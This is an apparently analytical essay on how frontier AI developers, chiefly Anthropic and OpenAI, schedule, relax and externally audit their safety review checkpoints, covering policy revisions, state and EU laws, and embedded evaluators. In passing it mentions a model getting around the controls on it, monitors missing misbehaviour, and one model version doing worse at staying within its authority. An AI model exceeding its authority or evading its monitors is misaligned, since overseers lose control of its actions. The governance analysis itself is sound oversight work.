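Catastrophes are also too rare to measure this way. Suppose one release in 200 would cause severe harm, and a good review would reduce this to one in 400. The chance that 100 releases would cause no severe harm would be 61 percent without the review and 78 percent with it. A developer with a clean record could not tell whether the review had helped. The average firm in the British sample made 35,000 changes a year, so it could learn from its failures in a way that no AI laboratory can.

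DORA's recommended alternatives may also work less well for AI. It suggests that a colleague check each change while automated tests look for faults. A colleague can often tell what a few lines of code will do by reading them, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. A new model also arrives all at once, whereas developers can split a software project into small releases.

The finding about batches probably does apply. If each chatbot update has to wait two months for approval, developers will combine several of them. Changes can cause harm in combination even if each looked harmless when staff tested it alone, as happened with OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

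### Ways to shorten the wait

A developer can reduce a bottleneck by finishing each review sooner, running several reviews at once, or sending fewer models to the slow part of the process, but each option involves a tradeoff.

OpenAI added automated tests to its 2025 rules partly because it now updates models too often to examine each one in depth. Staff examine in depth only the models whose test scores suggest danger. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that Johannes Heidecke, who then led this work, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

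In the example with a new model every 35 days, if automated tests cleared half of the models immediately, the 30-day review would receive one every 70 days. The average time to clearance for the models sent to review would fall from 210 days to about 53.

A developer loses the chance to notice something that nobody thought to test. Good automated tests are also becoming expensive. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, to build a harder cybersecurity test using serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. At those prices, the flaws for a 20-flaw test would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it.

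**Parallel review.** Testers can start during training, so most of their work is done by the time the model is finished. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would let outside groups do this, but it had named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). By November it had four partners. One of them, METR, is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.

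Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators would need earlier access even if nobody were in a hurry, partly because testing the finished model reveals little about the company's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

Parallel review needs additional skilled testers, who are scarce, and more computing power when training needs it most. Staff still have to repeat the important tests on the finished model.

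Anthropic's Risk Reports use a single analysis to cover several models, which makes sense when the models share safeguards and pose similar dangers. A company with three models of similar ability can write the argument about stolen weights once, because the same security protects all three.

The argument for sharing an analysis across models is weaker for behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authority, although the two were successive versions from the same developer. An analysis that treated them as one model would have missed the difference. A mistake in a shared analysis also affects every model it covers.

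DORA advises against putting all changes through the same process, because reviewers can then give less attention to the risky ones. According to *Management Practices for Software*, a set of study notes on *Accelerate*, companies that required outside approval only for high-risk changes did not perform significantly better or worse than others. If that is right, a company can keep a strict review for its riskiest changes without slowing everything else down.

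It is hard to tell which changes are small before anyone has examined them. OpenAI, for example, expected its sycophantic GPT-4o update to be minor. People are also tempted to overuse a fast route. Emergency changes, which skip or speed up some of the usual steps, made up 3 to 5 percent of all changes in the British study, but almost 20 percent at some firms. A laboratory could guard against this by having someone outside the product team choose the route for each change, and by fully reviewing a random sample of the changes that took the fast one.

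A developer can apply strong protections before establishing that a model needs them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it used its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had designed for models that could substantially help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this capability in earlier models but could not do so for Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model had the capability, and it continued to study the question after the release.

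This was a good decision because the slowest part of the review no longer delayed the model, and the public was protected whichever answer turned out to be right. However, ordinary users got stricter filters they might not have needed. Biologists were the most likely to notice, since a filter can flag a legitimate biology question as dangerous. Anthropic also had to pay for the extra computing and security.

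The approach works only for dangers that the safeguards address. Filters that block questions about weapons, for example, don't stop a model from exceeding its authority while fixing a program. A developer may also lose interest in finding out how dangerous its model is, even though it will need to know this when it approaches the next threshold.

The safeguards also have to exist before they are needed. Anthropic published an outline of its ASL-3 protections in October 2024, seven months before it used them. The protections included filters that check questions and answers as they appear, slower monitoring for anything the filters miss, and a procedure for responding quickly to new jailbreaks. If Anthropic had started building them only when its tests became inconclusive, it would have had to delay the model or release it without them.

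## Who may move a checkpoint

Anthropic changed what its ASL-3 protections had to achieve eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under them. Its policy already exempted the company from stopping highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state, and version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk.

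That may be right, but outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic had found a mistake in its standard or had struggled to meet it in time. The company that runs a review is usually the first to learn that a rule is out of date, because it sees the tests, the models and the delays. It also gains the most from relaxing the rule. Bad rules would last too long if only outsiders could change a checkpoint, but a company free to change it might drop good rules at the first expensive product delay.

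### Moving a review, lowering its standard and removing it

A company can relocate a review by changing the point at which work must stop, change its standard by altering what reviewers must find before work may continue, or remove it by no longer requiring work to stop. Anthropic changed a standard in May 2025, and OpenAI removed a review that year when it decided to stop tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework.

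Moving a review can have the same effect as removing it for some dangers. Suppose a company moves its review of a coding agent from just before staff use to just before public release. Reviewers ask the same questions and apply the same standard, and the review still protects against misuse by customers. But nobody now checks the agent before it can alter the company's own code.

A company can also weaken a review without changing the rules, by removing the people who carry it out. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) recounts a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

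### What Anthropic dropped and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic would have to pause if the safeguards for the next level of capability were not ready. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment.

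It also dropped some requirements that would have applied later. GovAI points out that protection against theft by the most capable states, known as RAND Security Level 4, became an industry-wide recommendation. Anthropic also withdrew its promise that, once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, the company would write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had made the risks acceptable. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explanation. It kept the ASL-3 protections already in use.

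In exchange, Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with dates. The company calls the goals nonbinding and grades its own progress on them. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that clearly works better and costs about the same.

Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than many readers thought. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. GovAI describes the 2026 change as a reversal: Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could lower them if others did not match them, but it now starts with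 weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes two situations in which the company will delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race with a competitor that can't make that argument.

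### The reasons for the change

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If a careful company paused while others continued without strong protections, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

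Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

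Another reason was that one company may be unable to meet the highest standards alone. RAND, a research organisation, considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and expects that achieving it will require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the future safeguards to be easy to meet. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy, which counts in its favour because few outsiders would have noticed if it had done so.

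Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, also argues that staff can write reports more candidly when the findings carry no automatic penalty. Under the old rules, a finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop development, perhaps for years. Karnofsky felt that staff were under enormous pressure to find that models fell short of the threshold, though he does not think they made unreasonable calls. He also thinks that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 target led many teams to cooperate on resisting jailbreaks, whereas the next level seemed so remote that it gave staff little useful direction.

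This argument about incentives is persuasive, but it applies to every checkpoint with serious consequences. Anyone who reports a bad result will suffer from it if they also want the product to succeed. One remedy is to remove the consequence, and another is to let someone with no stake in the product make the finding. Karnofsky was reluctant to require outside review early because nobody had much experience of it and an unreasonable reviewer could do a lot of damage. That objection was stronger in February 2026 than in November, by which time METR had published two assessments based on extensive confidential material from Anthropic.

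The collective action argument is harder to settle. OpenAI paused some of its most important work twice in 2026 and remained one of the leading developers, so a company can survive a stop of a few weeks. This is little evidence that it could survive a stop of a year or more, the kind Karnofsky feared.

### GovAI's assessment and Mowshowitz's criticism

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's assessment, at first disliked the new version but later viewed it more positively. They think Anthropic had three options. It could pause when the time came and fall behind. It could keep the promise and then use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could openly drop the promise and offer something else, which they prefer. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

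They still have serious concerns. A pause would have given governments a credible warning, and a report in which the company admits high risk while justifying deployment will not have the same effect. Other companies may also back away from pausing without publishing similar reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest it could at least have promised to maintain minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to require board approval for models above a certain level of capability.

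Mowshowitz is much harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and mainly objects that the new policy has "no pre-deployment gate mechanism". Anthropic promises a strong argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is strong. Mowshowitz thinks a company can always convince itself that its argument is strong if the decision matters enough. The old levels were useful to outsiders because they would have forced Anthropic either to do something expensive or to admit that it had not.

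Mowshowitz also worries that without the promise to pause under certain conditions, Anthropic may stop doing the preparation that makes a pause practical, such as planning what to do with idle computers and anxious customers. Mowshowitz thinks the most likely situation is the one the policy leaves open, in which a strong competitor has worse safety measures and Anthropic has no significant lead.

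Anthropic's current policy still requires approval from someone with authority, so the complaint about the missing gate is slightly too strong. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions, and the chief executive and the officer together judge whether a risk assessment is adequate. However, no particular finding now obliges them to withhold approval.

Karnofsky and Mowshowitz disagree most about what a written promise can do. Karnofsky expects that a company would abandon a promise once keeping it required a major sacrifice, so he prefers candid reports that colleagues and the public can compare. Mowshowitz wants the promise because breaking it would be embarrassing. Both could be partly right, since a promise that a company would break under extreme pressure may still hold under moderate pressure, and most decisions a safety officer faces involve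 moderate pressure.

### What changed after February

Anthropic changed the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company may pause even where its promises about competitors do not apply. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers. Managers who dislike a likely critic can therefore no longer choose a friendlier reviewer without the trust's agreement. But the trust cannot use these powers to hold back a model, and a review it demands may stay private.

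Outside review is otherwise required only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable. The reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the trust, and have 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally made their decision. Anthropic hopes the outside review will be finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and says it may require this later.

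Version 3.4, in July, added a requirement that Anthropic disclose each redaction in a public report. It also lets the company show the unredacted report to as few as 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. The company's growth and the sensitivity of some details are fair reasons for this second change, but fewer employees can now notice if the public version leaves out something important.

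Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust has indirect influence because it elects board members, but it can't veto changes. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed. It doesn't have to invite comments beforehand.

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

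OpenAI dealt with the same problem by writing an exception into its 2025 Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

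These conditions are better than an unlimited right to adapt, and the announcement would let outsiders argue about the decision. But the least careful developer effectively sets the minimum level of protection. If a competitor released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remain "more protective" with very few of its own.

The clause makes most sense for misuse. If an attacker can already download a competitor's unprotected model that gives the same help as OpenAI's, a filter on OpenAI's model prevents little harm, because the attacker will use the other one. The clause makes much less sense for harm that a model does by itself. If two companies each run a model with a 1 percent chance per year of causing a disaster, the combined chance is almost 2 percent. The competitor's carelessness doesn't reduce the harm OpenAI's model might do. A well-drafted clause would apply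 only to misuse, and Anthropic's argument about collective action has the same limit.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company explained that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds imagined in the document, most of which dates from 2023. A rule written for a hypothetical model may well need more detail once the model exists, but OpenAI announced the rewrite when it already suspected that Astra might be Critical, a rating that could require it to halt development under the 2025 text.

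Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated the model Critical under the existing framework instead of waiting for easier rules. A company gives outsiders much less cause for suspicion when it applies the old rule to its current model and changes the rule for later ones.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December. It has published related documents, including its guidelines on safety cases for training and its three-stage scheme of November, and these add checkpoints where the 2025 framework had few. Until the rewritten framework is published, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the Critical threshold will still require the company to stop, or whether the clause about competitors will remain.

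### Checkpoints that a company cannot move alone

Since 2025, lawmakers have created some duties that a company cannot cancel by editing its own policy. Most require the company to assess, record and report. None requires a developer to get government permission before releasing a model.

| Law | Binding from | What it requires at a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Assessment and reduction of large-scale risks from the most capable models |
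| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A public report at each new release, and assessment of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A published safety framework and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | A yearly audit by an independent body |

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which explains how to comply with it, is voluntary. A company that signs the code must set in advance the points in a model's life that will trigger lighter tests, defined by time, training compute, stage of development or access. It must complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the European market, and normally send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by then.

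The code treats at least 20 business days (four weeks) as adequate time for most evaluations. METR had three weeks with GPT-5. Signatories must record how and why they change their safety frameworks, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.

Under the code, a company may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This comes close to a legally backed safety checkpoint, but the company writes the criteria for acceptable risk. The European Commission's strongest powers come later, when it can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

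California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The developer must use the report to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outsiders took part in them. Its framework must also cover risks from internal use, including a model getting around the controls on it. The developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of these internal-use risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it has set.

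The law also requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to accept the justification. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state therefore enforces a company's commitments only until the company changes them.

Penalties for breaking a framework may encourage companies to write vaguer ones. Mowshowitz wonders whether Anthropic calls its safety goals nonbinding partly to avoid violating SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Companies can also limit their exposure by meeting their statutory duties through a separate document, as Anthropic does with its Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI with its Frontier Governance Framework. The legal rules on modification apply most clearly to those documents. The more ambitious voluntary policies,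 in which both companies describe their thresholds for the worst dangers, are probably easier to change.

New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. The deadline for reporting an incident is much shorter than California's 15 days, which matters if other developers might have the same flaw.

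The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor can check whether a company followed its written rules, a check the company would otherwise do itself. The audits start in 2028, though, and a yearly audit would usually examine a release decision months after it was made, so it would do more to deter a company from skipping reviews than to stop the release of a particular model.

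### The outside assessors of late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily promised independent evaluators employee-like access, and both had named their first partners by mid-November.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. The team's six members get company laptops, desks and internal tools, with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

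OpenAI's four assessors have narrower tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of one such agreement. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They can see some of those tests, the raw reasoning of several models, and safety case documents. Transluce takes no payment. It may ask for more access and will report any access OpenAI refuses.

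| Assessor and host | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, at about the level of the company's own risk assessors | Its own assessments, with redactions in fixed categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Snapshots, test runs and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, subject to redaction of confidential information |
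| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, snapshots, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Several models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and selected tests | Results on released models only |

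The announced terms give none of these assessors the power to stop a training run or a release. Transluce comes closest to having someone to appeal to, because it can take a dispute to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The committee will also receive Transluce's full findings, including those on the unreleased model that Transluce may not discuss in public. The committee oversees release decisions, so the findings could lead it to intervene. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on decisions.

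NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work for OpenAI, which is useful but different from independent scrutiny. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027, so the limits may loosen.

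Even when reviewers have broad access, the public may be able to check little of what they found. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, a broader right than the one it described in October, which covered fixed categories. The company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the details could help other developers advance faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

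That is a reasonable compromise when the evidence itself shows how to make faster progress. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The arrangement works best if the assessor is willing to disagree in public, as METR did over whether Anthropic's models had crossed their early-warning threshold.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September 2026, should lead more companies to hire auditors. Anthropic says it pledged under the accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire theirs by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due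 a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know exactly what those standards require. The auditors' contracts will largely determine what they may see and publish, and the accord gives the public no legal right to their findings.

### Five tests for a proposed change

These cases suggest five tests for a company that wants to move, lower or remove a checkpoint.

- **A stated reason.** The company should explain why the old rule fails to reduce risk, or why it costs more than it is worth. That a rule is hard to meet is not enough, because this is also true of many good rules.
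- **Evidence.** Someone outside the company should be able to check at least part of the case, such as records of how often a review found a problem.
- **A replacement for the protection lost.** The new arrangement should address the same danger early enough to prevent it.
- **A decision-maker other than the product team.** The person who approves the change should not answer for the launch date.
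- **A public record.** Anyone should be able to compare the old and new texts and see when and why they changed.

The tests are useful because they make an unjustified change harder to propose. Suppose, with invented figures, that over several years a company considers relaxing 100 rules, 30 of which are outdated. It proposes to relax those 30 and 28 others that are merely inconvenient, so to an outsider, any given proposal has only a 52 percent chance of being justified. If the tests deter three-quarters of the unjustified proposals and none of the justified ones, 37 proposals remain, and 81 percent of them are justified. Tests that demand too much paperwork would also deter good changes, so they should be strictest when the danger is severe and irreversible.

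Anthropic's move from three-month to six-month testing in October 2024 passes. Its decision to drop the promise to pause is disputed.

| Test | Longer testing interval | Dropping the promise to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Frequent rounds left too little time to improve the tests | A lone pause could leave careless developers in front |
| Evidence | Anthropic's own review found tests without basic elicitation | Thresholds had proved ambiguous, but the feared race had not happened |
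| Replacement | More thorough tests, with the fourfold compute trigger still in place | Risk Reports, a roadmap and some outside review |
| Decision-maker | The board, after consulting the trust | The board, after consulting the trust |
| Public record | The changelog gives the reason | A new text, with long public explanations |

The longer interval moved the checkpoint, but Anthropic still tested for the same dangers. The evidence is the weakest part of the case for the change, because the company was judging itself. But if its judgement had been wrong, Anthropic could easily have gone back to three months.

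Anthropic's decision to replace its promise to pause easily passes the tests of reason and public record. Its evidence was a forecast about its competitors, which reasonable people can dispute. The replacement is the main difficulty because the new documents mostly describe a dangerous model, which the old promise was meant to stop. GovAI thinks the added openness largely compensates for this because the old promise would probably have failed anyway. Mowshowitz thinks nothing compensates for losing the obligation to stop.

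Mowshowitz has the better argument on this test, because a published report cannot prevent a harm that occurs before anyone acts on it. Anthropic could fix much of the problem without restoring an automatic pause. The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing. If Anthropic required their approval whenever a report found a high absolute risk, whatever the justification, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could no longer accept that risk by themselves.
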